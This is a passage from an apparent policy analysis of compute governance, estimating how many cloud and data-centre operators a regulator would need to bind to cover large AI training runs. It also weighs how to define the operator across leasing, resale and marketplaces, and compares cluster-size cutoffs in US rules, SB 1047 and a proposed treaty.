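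Contracts signed since then have lengthened the list. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of $396.7 billion to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. It also reports deals with the neoclouds Fluidstack ($50 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a $45 billion contract with Nscale for 460 megawatts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reports that another $10 billion will go to Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched.

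These eight contracts total about $543 billion, 27% of which goes to operators outside the original seven. That share is rough because the contracts run for different periods and the amount for CoreWeave is missing, but it suggests that a rule binding only those seven firms would cover noticeably less of Anthropic's compute now than a year ago. One reason for the shift is that Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of orders, while neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners already have land and power.

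Nebius, which supplies Meta, brings the list to 12 operators. The list is probably incomplete, because The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts. Anthropic may also become an operator itself, since Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, partners would provide the buildings, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity. It therefore isn't obvious which of them the law should call the operator.

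A regulator that cares only about AI chips can leave out some suppliers, such as Akamai. IT Pro's *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* describes a seven-year deal for work that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), so a count of AI chips would miss it.

A government could also ask developers to name their suppliers and compare their answers with the operators' reports. That would be easier than guessing which startup will sign the next contract, but it works only for developers the government already knows about. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far, so it leaves out Chinese developers that may be competitive with less compute.

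A developer's total compute also doesn't show what it is training. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users. Anthropic put less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 toward serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A regulator worried about a particular kind of model would have to look for the run that trains it.

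### Finding any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The number of chips a run needs is its total number of operations, divided by the number that one chip completes during the run. Take an H100 at its dense 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, and suppose that it achieves 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.40 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,200 chips

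This is a realistic size for a training run. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000. xAI used 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle for Grok 2.

At least eight companies outside China had 29,200 H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceX's AI business and Tesla. The number of other neoclouds that did is less certain. If CoreWeave's claim about the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe refers to computing power, those 15 together own at most 852,000 H100-equivalents. All of them could have 29,200 only if they were fairly similar in size.

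Company sizes are usually more uneven than that. Often the second-largest company is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. If the 15 neoclouds follow this pattern and own the full 852,000, the largest has about 257,000 and eight of them have at least 29,200. If they own only half as much in total, four have at least 29,200. The table extends this calculation to other training runs, assuming smaller neoclouds continue the pattern.

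| Length of run | Precision | Share of peak speed | H100s needed | Neoclouds with that many, besides CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16-bit | 40% | 97,500 | 1–2 |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 34% | 38,200 | 3–6 |
| 100 days | 16-bit | 40% | 29,200 | 4–8 |
| 180 days | 16-bit | 40% | 16,200 | 7–15 |
| 100 days | 8-bit | 40% | 14,600 | 8–17 |
| 180 days | 8-bit | 40% | 8,100 | 15–31 |

A developer that trains at 8 bits and is willing to wait could therefore use an operator less than a third as large as the basic calculation suggests. The last column is a rough estimate because it depends on CoreWeave's claim and an assumed pattern, but the direction is clear.

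Clouds in Asia, government-backed projects and companies that run chips for themselves would add to the count, but nobody has published their sizes. The unlisted owners together have about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, so at most 116 of them could have 29,200 each. The real number must be far lower, because some owners are much larger and many are smaller. A reasonable guess is a total of 20 to 40 operators outside China at the end of 2025.

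The number is probably rising quickly. Meta's five-year, $3 billion contract with Nebius would pay for about 51,000 H100-equivalents at $1.34 per H100-equivalent-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for such contracts. Volta's six-year, $10 billion contract would pay for about 142,000 at the same price, or 109,000 if prices are 30% higher. Even a 50-megawatt site, the smallest that Anthropic reportedly considers, could power about 34,000 H100s if all the electricity went to computing equipment. An operator with 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would pass 29,200 within a year if it grew as fast as the world's total stock, which roughly tripled in 2025.

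### Finding any customer with about 750 H100s

The US rule of November 2026 uses a limit equivalent to 758 H100s. Many companies can afford to supply or rent that much computing power. An operator needs about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to supply it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost of a GB200, including networking, at less than $50,000, so the equipment would cost under $15 million. It would draw about 0.6 megawatts. A customer paying $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent would spend about $13 million a year.

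The size pattern used above gives 170 to 340 neoclouds in the US and Europe with at least 758 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's looser list of 209 providers worldwide falls within that range.

SemiAnalysis's coverage claim also suggests that many of the small providers are large enough to qualify. Its 125 unrated providers would have an average of 0.04% of rentable GPUs each, which is more than 758 H100-equivalents if the rental market exceeds 1.9 million, and OpenAI alone was renting about 1.7 million. The average may hide a few medium-sized firms and many tiny ones, so perhaps only half of the 125 would qualify. But the list keeps growing, and a regulator starting in late 2026 should expect to deal with hundreds of firms.

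Even that might not be enough. A customer could rent 190 H100s from each of four providers and have 760 altogether. To notice this, the regulator would need reports from operators with far fewer than 758 H100s, and a way to recognise the same customer in all four reports. A training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations is harder to divide this way because the chips have to exchange data constantly, although a developer could still move from one operator to another partway through.

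### What the unlisted owners could supply

A rule that binds the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX would miss the unlisted 17% of the world's compute, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. This excludes compute with Chinese owners, which an American regulator would struggle to reach. At 29,200 H100-equivalents per run, the missed compute is enough for 116 simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that wanted to avoid the rule couldn't rent most of it, but if it could, the rule would be nearly useless against that developer.

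Some of the unlisted owners' chips weren't running yet. If these owners install chips as fast as everyone else, between 2 million and 2.7 million were working. Some, such as those in the US national laboratories and Tesla's 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, are not for rent. The remainder probably also includes smuggled chips in China, which could support Chinese training runs but are no use to a customer looking for an ordinary American or European cloud.

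Much of the compute that clouds rent out is already committed to customers. Five-year contracts are typical for large AI clouds, according to SemiAnalysis. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that little capacity was idle. Anthropic also states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds its available compute.

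The remaining capacity is scattered. Ten operators with 3,000 free chips each together have enough for a training run, but a developer would have to make ten separate clusters work as one. The table shows how much these limits reduce the total. The shares in the second row follow from Epoch AI's estimates of installation times. The other percentages are assumptions, since nobody publishes the actual figures.

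| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held by unlisted owners | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Share that is working | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of that which owners rent out | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Share of that without a contract | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Free to rent, in H100-equivalents** | **102,000** | **326,000** | **612,000** |
| Share of that in blocks of 29,200 or more | 25% | 50% | 75% |
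| **Training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations** | **Less than 1** | **5–6** | **15–16** |

So the number of runs falls from 116 to between zero and about 16, but even the middle case leaves a determined developer with several options.

The estimate also covers only capacity that a new customer could rent immediately. A customer the regulator would like to know about may already hold a contract, so a regulator that wants to see current users shouldn't subtract any contracted capacity.

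An owner that doesn't rent out its chips may start doing so. Until May 2026, SpaceX's AI developer probably used all of Colossus 1 itself. The deal with Anthropic then put 280,000 H100-equivalents on the rental market, enough for nearly ten runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Meta may start selling capacity too, according to Epoch AI. Both companies are on the list of seven, but an unlisted owner such as Tesla could also start renting out its chips.

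### Choosing a measure of coverage

For the largest developers, the useful measure is the share of their compute that bound operators supply. The hyperscalers' 71% share of world compute is a poor substitute because it includes the chips Meta uses to choose advertisements and leaves out the SpaceX chips that train Grok. Measured by the developers' compute, binding seven operators was enough at the end of 2025. A regulator would have to recalculate this share at least once a year because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the market and signing with new suppliers. In an example from Epoch AI, the two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years.

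The share of compute a rule covers is a misleading measure of how well it covers training runs. If a rule covers 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents and one company owns the other 1%, that company has 200,000 and could host six runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at once. If a second rule covers only 90% but leaves out 400 companies with 5,000 each, none of them could host such a run within 180 days, even at 8-bit precision. The second rule leaves out ten times as much compute but is much harder to evade, at least for a developer that stays with one operator.

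The regulator should therefore judge coverage by the size of the largest operator it leaves out. On the basic assumptions, that operator should have fewer than 29,200 H100-equivalents, but a regulator that accounts for slower runs and 8-bit training would aim for a limit of about 8,000. By the rough estimate above, it would then need to bind 15 to 31 neoclouds besides CoreWeave, instead of four to eight. It doesn't need to know the small operators' exact total compute, which nobody knows.

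For customers who need about 750 H100s, the size of each omitted operator matters less, because almost any of them could be large enough. The omitted operators' total free capacity is a better measure. Having that capacity scattered across operators doesn't help the regulator, since a small customer needs only one small block. In the middle case above, the 326,000 H100-equivalents free to rent would be enough for about 430 customers with 758 each. The low case would be enough for more than 130. Binding the next 15 neoclouds would reduce these numbers but wouldn't bring them close to zero.

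Free capacity also depends on demand. In 2026 AI companies were competing for almost every available chip, so a customer turned away by the large operators might have had to wait or pay much more elsewhere. If demand fell and half of the rentable capacity in the middle case had no contract, free capacity would rise from 326,000 to 816,000 H100-equivalents. A rule binding the same firms would then leave room for more than a thousand such customers.

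## Deciding who the operator is when capacity is leased or resold

When a company leases or resells capacity, one firm may run the AI chips while another decides who may use them, so it isn't obvious which is the operator. CoreWeave runs chips that it rents to Microsoft, and Microsoft decides whether to use them itself or rent them to somebody else. A regulator has to decide which companies in such a chain to bind before it can count them.

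BIS faced this problem in January 2025, when it revised its programme for approving data centres. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS recognised that one party may own the data centre, another may guard it, and others may own the computing equipment, handle its software security or use the compute. BIS has since withdrawn the diffusion rule, but companies still divide these roles.

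### From the landlord to the developer

CoreWeave's filings document most of one chain of leasing and resale. A landlord leases space with power to CoreWeave, which installs its own chips and rents the capacity to Microsoft. Microsoft rents compute to OpenAI, among others. The last link is the least certain. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft resells some neocloud capacity, but that doesn't establish which of CoreWeave's chips, if any, OpenAI uses through Microsoft. The table is based on the assumption that it uses some.

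| Firm | Has a contract with | Knows the final customer? | Can observe use? | Can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | CoreWeave | Probably not | Probably only the site's power use | Yes, but for everyone on the site |
| CoreWeave | Landlord, Microsoft | Only if Microsoft or OpenAI tells it | Yes, though perhaps less if Microsoft uses its own software | Yes, for the machines Microsoft rents |
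| Microsoft | CoreWeave, OpenAI | Yes | Yes, through billing and its own software | Yes, for OpenAI alone |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | It is the final customer | Yes, including code and data | Only by stopping its own work |

A landlord can have considerable power over a cloud provider that rents its data centre. CoreWeave says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it leases or licenses its existing data-centre space and doesn't control how those facilities operate. Some leases leave even the backup generators to the landlord. CoreWeave also warns investors that building owners could end their contracts or shut a site down. But a landlord that cut off a site's electricity would stop the work of every customer there, and CoreWeave's 43 data centres held an average of about 18,000 H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025.

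CoreWeave can observe much more. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) describes software called Mission Control, which the company and its customers use to set up machines, schedule jobs and monitor performance. This software should provide most of the usage records a regulator might want, but a customer as large as Microsoft may insist on its own. Microsoft has OpenAI's name and billing records but may depend on CoreWeave for data on power and network traffic. A regulator may therefore need records from both companies to learn who ran a large job and how large it was.

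The regulator also has to define the final customer. Microsoft runs some of OpenAI's models itself and sells access to them. Epoch AI points out that a developer may have no operational control over such compute and so can't move it to research. Since April 2026, OpenAI hasn't received a share of the revenue from this service either, so Microsoft looks like the final customer for those chips, even though the model is OpenAI's. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute its cloud partners use to serve its models and books all the revenue.

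These choices could change Epoch AI's estimates of the two developers' compute by around 10–25%. A regulator would probably do best to treat the firm that decides what software the chips run as the operator. Looking past that firm to its customers would mean identifying everyone who sends a question to a chatbot.

### CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and about 67% in 2025, when no other customer reached 10%. If Microsoft's share of capacity matched its share of revenue, it was renting about 520,000 of the 781,000 H100-equivalents in CoreWeave's working fleet. This estimate is probably too high for the end of 2025, because the fleet more than doubled during the year and other customers were signing large contracts.

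When a neocloud has only a few large customers, they are easy to identify but awkward to cut off. CoreWeave would risk two-thirds of its revenue by refusing service to Microsoft. It also finances most of its equipment with debt that depends on "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it, so it might have trouble repaying its lenders if it stopped providing that capacity. A law that requires a neocloud to cut off its main customer should at least protect it from breach-of-contract claims.

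CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft is falling. Its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion during 2025, while the largest customer's share of it fell from 85% to no more than 35%. CoreWeave lists orders of up to $6.5 billion from OpenAI, running to May 2031, and up to $14.2 billion from Meta, running to December 2031. OpenAI can therefore rent CoreWeave's chips directly, and possibly through Microsoft too. A regulator would have to add OpenAI's direct rentals to any through Microsoft to know how much CoreWeave capacity it uses.

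### Counting chips twice, or not at all

Suppose a regulator asks each operator how much compute it supplies. CoreWeave reports 781,000 H100-equivalents, including 520,000 it rents to Microsoft, and Microsoft reports the same 520,000 along with its own chips. The total includes those 520,000 twice. If the regulator divides that total by an independent estimate of world compute, 20 million H100-equivalents, it overstates its coverage by 2.6 percentage points.

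Double counting could also push a small reseller above a size cutoff because of chips that another firm already reports. The regulator can prevent both problems by counting each chip under the firm that runs it and asking operators to list rented capacity separately, with the supplier's name and the site.

The opposite and more serious mistake is to require only chip owners to identify their customers. Suppose CoreWeave leases chips to Microsoft, which provides the capacity to OpenAI. CoreWeave meets its duty by verifying Microsoft's identity, and Microsoft has no duty because it doesn't own the chips. Both companies can obey the law without telling the regulator that OpenAI is using them.

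Vague wording can have the same result. Norway's data-centre law places security and information duties on the "operator", according to Legal 500's *Building For Compliance, Not Just For Capacity* (2026). The term covers both firms that sell data-centre services, such as space, power, cooling or physical security, and firms that run data centres above a certain electrical capacity. A landlord like CoreWeave's would belong to the first group, even with only one tenant.

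Treating the landlord as the operator makes sense for physical security but not for customer identification, because the landlord knows its tenant and not the tenant's customers. If the landlord and tenant each leave record-keeping to the other, nobody will have the records. Legal 500 advises companies to settle early who is responsible for customer and equipment information, because the answer isn't always obvious.

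Under the US rule of November 2026, when a foreign data centre needs authorisation, the duty falls on the "owner, operator, or other party making the transfer", as National Law Review puts it. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. This breadth makes it hard for any one type of company to claim that the rule doesn't apply to it, but it may also leave several companies arguing about which of them made the transfer. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) tells companies to ask both who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

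### SpaceX becomes a provider

An owner can also become a provider with little warning, as SpaceX did in May 2026. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the same terms.

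Bavto (2026) reports that Anthropic has exclusive use of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a revised prospectus that puts Anthropic's total at about 325,000, including some in Colossus 2. That leaves roughly 100,000 in Colossus 2, where SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5.

In June SpaceX agreed to supply Google with about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after December 2026, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX's finance chief later announced another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts over six months. At the monthly prices per GPU in the Anthropic and Google deals (about $3,800 and $8,400), that sum would pay for 130,000 to 290,000 GPUs.

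The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) now calls SpaceX a neocloud. One unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter. Its computing capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

A rule limited to companies that rent out compute would not have applied to SpaceX in April 2026 but would have in May. If its customers left, the rule might stop applying three months later. A simpler rule would bind any firm with as much capacity as SpaceX and require it to notify the regulator before taking its first outside customer.

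The Google contract is harder to classify. If Google uses the chips for its own models, it is the final user and its contract is with SpaceX. If Google rents the chips to its cloud customers, the final users have contracts with Google. Google could switch between these uses without SpaceX knowing, so a rule that depends on the difference should require Google to report any switch.

SpaceX also has a conflict of interest because it competes with Anthropic. A duty to check customers' work could give it a reason to study how Anthropic trains models. Anthropic would probably accept checks on how many chips it uses, but more detailed checks might need an outside inspector.

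### Chips that a financing company owns

The legal owner of a chip may be a company that exists only to raise money for it. Epoch AI notes that data-centre developers or outside investors jointly own some of the compute it attributes to xAI, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to hold particular assets). The same will be true of Hyperion, Meta's planned data centre.

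A rule that binds legal owners would reach these companies, but some may have no engineers, customer records or access to the machines. Binding those would increase the number of regulated firms without increasing coverage. The rule could also make a size cutoff easy to avoid. A company with 40,000 chips could split them among ten vehicles with 4,000 each, all below a cutoff of 5,000. The regulator should therefore count all the chips one firm runs together, no matter how many companies own them.

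Loans cause less trouble, because a lender that takes chips as collateral doesn't normally run them and so needn't register. But if the borrower fails, the rule should make whoever takes over the machines responsible for keeping the customer records.

### Marketplaces for other people's chips

Marketplaces are the hardest case because they divide the operator's work among many parties. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, the host owns the machine and can unplug it but may not know who is renting it. The marketplace can keep the renter's account details and close the account, but it doesn't have to run any chips itself.

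A customer who wanted 758 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule, would need 95 hosts if each offered one server with eight. No host would be large enough to attract a regulator's attention, and only the marketplace could easily tell that all 95 had the same customer.

Binding the marketplace would leave the regulator with one firm to oversee instead of 95. A rule that applies to whoever contracts with the final user would cover a marketplace that buys capacity and sells it under its own name, but it may miss one that only introduces customers to hosts, because the customer's contract could be with each host. A marketplace could then avoid the rule by rewriting its terms. The law could prevent this by covering any firm that collects the payment or controls the customer's login, whatever the contract calls it.

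The marketplace may still have to trust a host's description of its chips and their location, and a customer could spread its work over several marketplaces. A host may also be a reseller, like many of the smaller providers that SemiAnalysis tested. But 95 servers in different places would be poorly suited to training a large model. They are more useful for running finished models or many small experiments.

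### Three ways to define the operator

The law could define the operator as the chip owner, whoever contracts with the final user, or whoever can switch access off. The table shows how many firms each definition binds in three of the cases above.

| Definition | CoreWeave's chips, rented to OpenAI through Microsoft | SpaceX's chips, rented to Anthropic | 95 hosts on one marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
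| Owns the chips | 1 (CoreWeave) | 1 (SpaceX), plus any joint owners | 95 |
| Contracts with the final user | 1 (Microsoft) | 1 (SpaceX) | 1, or 95 if the marketplace only makes introductions |
| Can switch access off | 3 (landlord, CoreWeave, Microsoft) | 1 (SpaceX), plus any landlord | 96, plus any landlords |

If the operator is defined as the owner of the hardware, the regulator has to bind only a few firms at the top of the market. The seven largest owners have about 78% of the world's compute and are fairly easy to find. But this definition misses resellers, which often have the customer's name, and covers financing companies that don't have it.

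Defining the operator as the firm that contracts with the final user is better for customer identification. This definition leaves out neoclouds that sell only to resellers, but it adds every reseller, including those that own no chips. Covering all the compute of the seven largest owners could therefore mean binding many more than seven firms, and nobody seems to have counted the resellers. The definition also needs a clause for companies that use their own chips, or it will miss most of Meta's compute.

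The third definition binds the most firms. CoreWeave alone could add as many as 43 landlords, or fewer if some own several of its sites. A regulator can exclude most of them by binding only firms that can cut off one customer without affecting the others. In the CoreWeave chain, that leaves CoreWeave and Microsoft.

It seems best to bind both Microsoft and CoreWeave and divide the duties between them. Microsoft would identify the customer, while CoreWeave would keep the usage records and cut off the machines if the regulator ordered it to. CoreWeave would also have to ask whether Microsoft resells the capacity, so that the regulator could match Microsoft's customer records to CoreWeave's usage records.

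A simpler option is to bind only CoreWeave and require it to collect customers' names from its resellers, much as a 2024 US proposal would have held American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers. This might work with a small reseller, but Microsoft has far more bargaining power than CoreWeave and would have good reason to keep its customer list from a supplier that also sells directly to OpenAI. Having Microsoft report directly to the regulator would be easier.

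### When binding a hyperscaler also covers a neocloud

If the law makes Microsoft identify every customer it supplies, regardless of who owns the chips, then binding Microsoft also covers the capacity it rents from CoreWeave and resells. That capacity was at most about 520,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Binding CoreWeave as well would then add only about 260,000, or 1.3% of the world's compute, instead of the nearly 4% it would add if the resold capacity weren't already covered. The gain would be larger if Microsoft kept some of the capacity for its own work and the law didn't cover internal use.

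Binding Microsoft doesn't cover the capacity it leases from CoreWeave if the law applies only to chips that Microsoft owns or data centres that it runs. In either case, it doesn't cover the capacity CoreWeave sells directly, which is a growing share. No customer accounts for more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog, so at least $43 billion of its future revenue will come from customers other than Microsoft. Some of those customers may be resellers that the law also binds, but OpenAI's $6.5 billion order is direct.

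Meta is a hyperscaler, but it also rents compute from CoreWeave under a $14.2 billion order. A rule that binds Meta only for compute it supplies to others would not cover that capacity, so the regulator would have to bind CoreWeave or make Meta report what it rents for its own use. The same applies to Meta's contract with Nebius.

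## Cutoffs on the size of a computing cluster or data centre

A regulator can avoid some of the problems with leases and resale by basing its rule on the size of the hardware. The law sets a cutoff for a cluster (chips joined by a fast network so they can work on one job) or for a whole data centre, and anyone who runs a larger one has duties. Such a rule needs no list of firms, and it can cover a company like SpaceX before it has any customers. But the regulator still has to choose a unit of measurement, a threshold and a definition of a single installation.

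### Three versions of one test

American officials and lawmakers wrote nearly the same test for computing clusters three times in less than a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) applied it to clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The Commerce Department proposed a revised version (Federal Register, 2024), and the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, contains a third.

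| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition | No condition |
| Network | "over 100 Gbit/s" | "greater than 300 Gbit/s" | "over 100 gigabits per second" |
| Speed | "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10<sup>20</sup>" | "theoretical maximum greater than 10<sup>20</sup>" | "at least 10<sup>20</sup>" |
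| Use | "for training AI" | "for AI training, without sparsity" | "can be used for training artificial intelligence" |
| Who has the duty | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | US persons who acquire, develop or come into possession of it | Anyone who operates it, except government bodies |
| Fate | Revoked in January 2025 | Never made final | Vetoed in September 2024 |

All three count "integer or floating-point operations" and require the machines to be "transitively connected". Two machines linked only through other machines therefore belong to the same cluster.

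The order required owners to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The figure of 10<sup>20</sup> was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. In its proposal, Commerce kept that figure, raised the network speed threshold and dropped the single-site condition. Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answered its questions within 30 days. The questions listed in the proposal are all about AI models. BIS could also have asked where a cluster was and how fast it ran, but the proposal didn't require it to.

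SB 1047 would have required more of operators. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, record the source of payment and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly and keep records for seven years. A first violation could have cost up to $50,000. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

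The bill set no time limit on "sufficient" compute, so an operator would have had to decide for itself how long a training run might reasonably take. At 16-bit speed, the 758 H100s in the November 2026 rule are sufficient for 10<sup>26</sup> operations if they run for more than ten years.

### From 10<sup>20</sup> to a number of chips

Dividing the cutoff by the speed of one H100 gives the equivalent number of H100s. That number depends on the numerical precision and on whether the chip's speed assumes sparsity.

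| Speed used | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 989.5 trillion | 101,100 |
| Dense 8-bit, or sparse 16-bit | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| Sparse 8-bit | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 |

The order left all three readings open, so a company with 60,000 H100s in one building couldn't tell whether it had to report. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest speed on the data sheet, while "for training AI" suggests the speed at whatever precision developers train with. Commerce removed the sparse readings and specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which is how chipmakers count. But it didn't name a precision, so the cutoff could still be either 50,500 or 101,100 H100s.

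Newer chips make this ambiguity worse. Nvidia's B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, and it is three times faster at 4 bits than at 8. If 4-bit training counts, fewer than 7,000 B300s reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Specifying "dense 16-bit" operations would have removed the ambiguity.

Even the lowest of these cutoffs could miss some large training runs. A cluster just under 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at 16 bits, running at 40% of its peak speed, completes 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. To catch every run of that size that finishes within 100 days, a regulator needs a cutoff of about 29,200 H100s, less than a third of the 16-bit figure.

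### How many installations pass

When Biden signed the order, probably no data centre exceeded its cutoff if speed is measured in dense 16-bit operations. CoreWeave's whole fleet was only 53,000 GPUs two months later, and Meta later trained Llama 3 405B with 16,000 H100s. The largest cloud companies had many more chips in total, so one or two of their sites may have exceeded the cutoff if speed is measured in 8-bit operations. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

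The test is much easier to pass now. SpaceX's Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at 16 bits. For most other owners, the available estimates cover the whole fleet and not each site, so counting sites takes some guesswork. Between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If 10–40% of them were in clusters above the 16-bit cutoff, and those clusters averaged 200,000 each, there were between 6 and 32 such clusters. If the world's stock tripled again in 2026 and clusters stayed the same size, there would be 18 to 96 by the end of the year. Clusters have probably grown as well, which would make the number smaller.

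The number of firms rises more slowly, because a few companies own most of the large sites. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, SpaceX, Tesla and the five hyperscalers each had more than 101,100 H100-equivalents in total. The table adds other neoclouds, using the size pattern from the earlier estimates, and assumes that every fleet triples each year.

| End of year | Operators with enough chips at 16-bit speed | At 8-bit speed |
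|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9–10 | 10–13 |
| 2026 | 11–15 | 15–23 |
| 2027 | 19–30 | 30–53 |

These figures are rough. They leave out China, Asian neoclouds and government projects, which would raise the totals, and they count a firm's whole fleet even if no single site meets the cutoff. Still, a test that bound almost no firms in 2023 would, with the same wording, bind about a dozen now and perhaps several dozen by the end of 2027.

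Part of the increase comes from companies buying more chips, and part from newer chips being more powerful. About 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200s match 101,100 H100s, and they use less electricity. A cluster at the cutoff needed about 149 megawatts at CoreWeave's 2024 average of 1,472 watts per H100. It needs about 117 megawatts at the ratio Epoch AI found in Abilene.

BIS acknowledged in its proposal that more companies would pass the thresholds as the technology advanced, and that updating the thresholds might limit the increase. SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to the size threshold for covered models from 2027, but not to the one for clusters.

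The bill also had a cost cutoff, which shifts in the opposite direction over time. A covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train and take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run of that size costs about $140 million at 16 bits. At Epoch AI's long-contract price of $1.34, the same run costs about $94 million and falls outside the bill. As computing gets cheaper, a customer can use more of it before the operator has to check anything.

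### A cutoff of 16 chips

The lowest cutoff, 16 H100-equivalents, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has a much more ambitious aim than the other proposals. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until someone can show that it is safe. It sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban most training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster above the cutoff would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

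That is about 6,300 times lower than the American test at 16 bits. The number follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at 8 bits and half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second:

- 10<sup>22</sup> operations take 7.3 days
- 10<sup>24</sup> operations take two years

An undeclared cluster could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but a banned run would take an impractical two years. If the cutoff were 1,600 H100s, an undeclared cluster could complete a banned run in about a week.

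Scher and colleagues also want to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower cutoff would also be harder to enforce. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their cutoff of 16 is already within that difficult range, yet they allow that it might have to fall to eight. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

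Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so covering most of the world's chips is not enough. The same reasoning supports judging a rule by the largest operator it leaves out, but they take it much further.

Nobody has counted the owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The owners missing from Epoch AI's list hold about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If between 5% and 20% of that capacity is in small installations averaging 50 H100-equivalents each, there are roughly 3,400 to 13,600 such installations. Many would belong to universities, hospitals and ordinary companies that have never rented out chips.

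This number will also grow as chips improve. The draft's example of a covered cluster is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. A single server with eight chips as fast as the GB200 would also be covered, at about 20 H100-equivalents. Seven such chips are enough to pass the cutoff, and they cost less than $350,000. A separate cutoff applies to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, so a cluster can be covered for its memory even if it is too slow to meet the speed cutoff.

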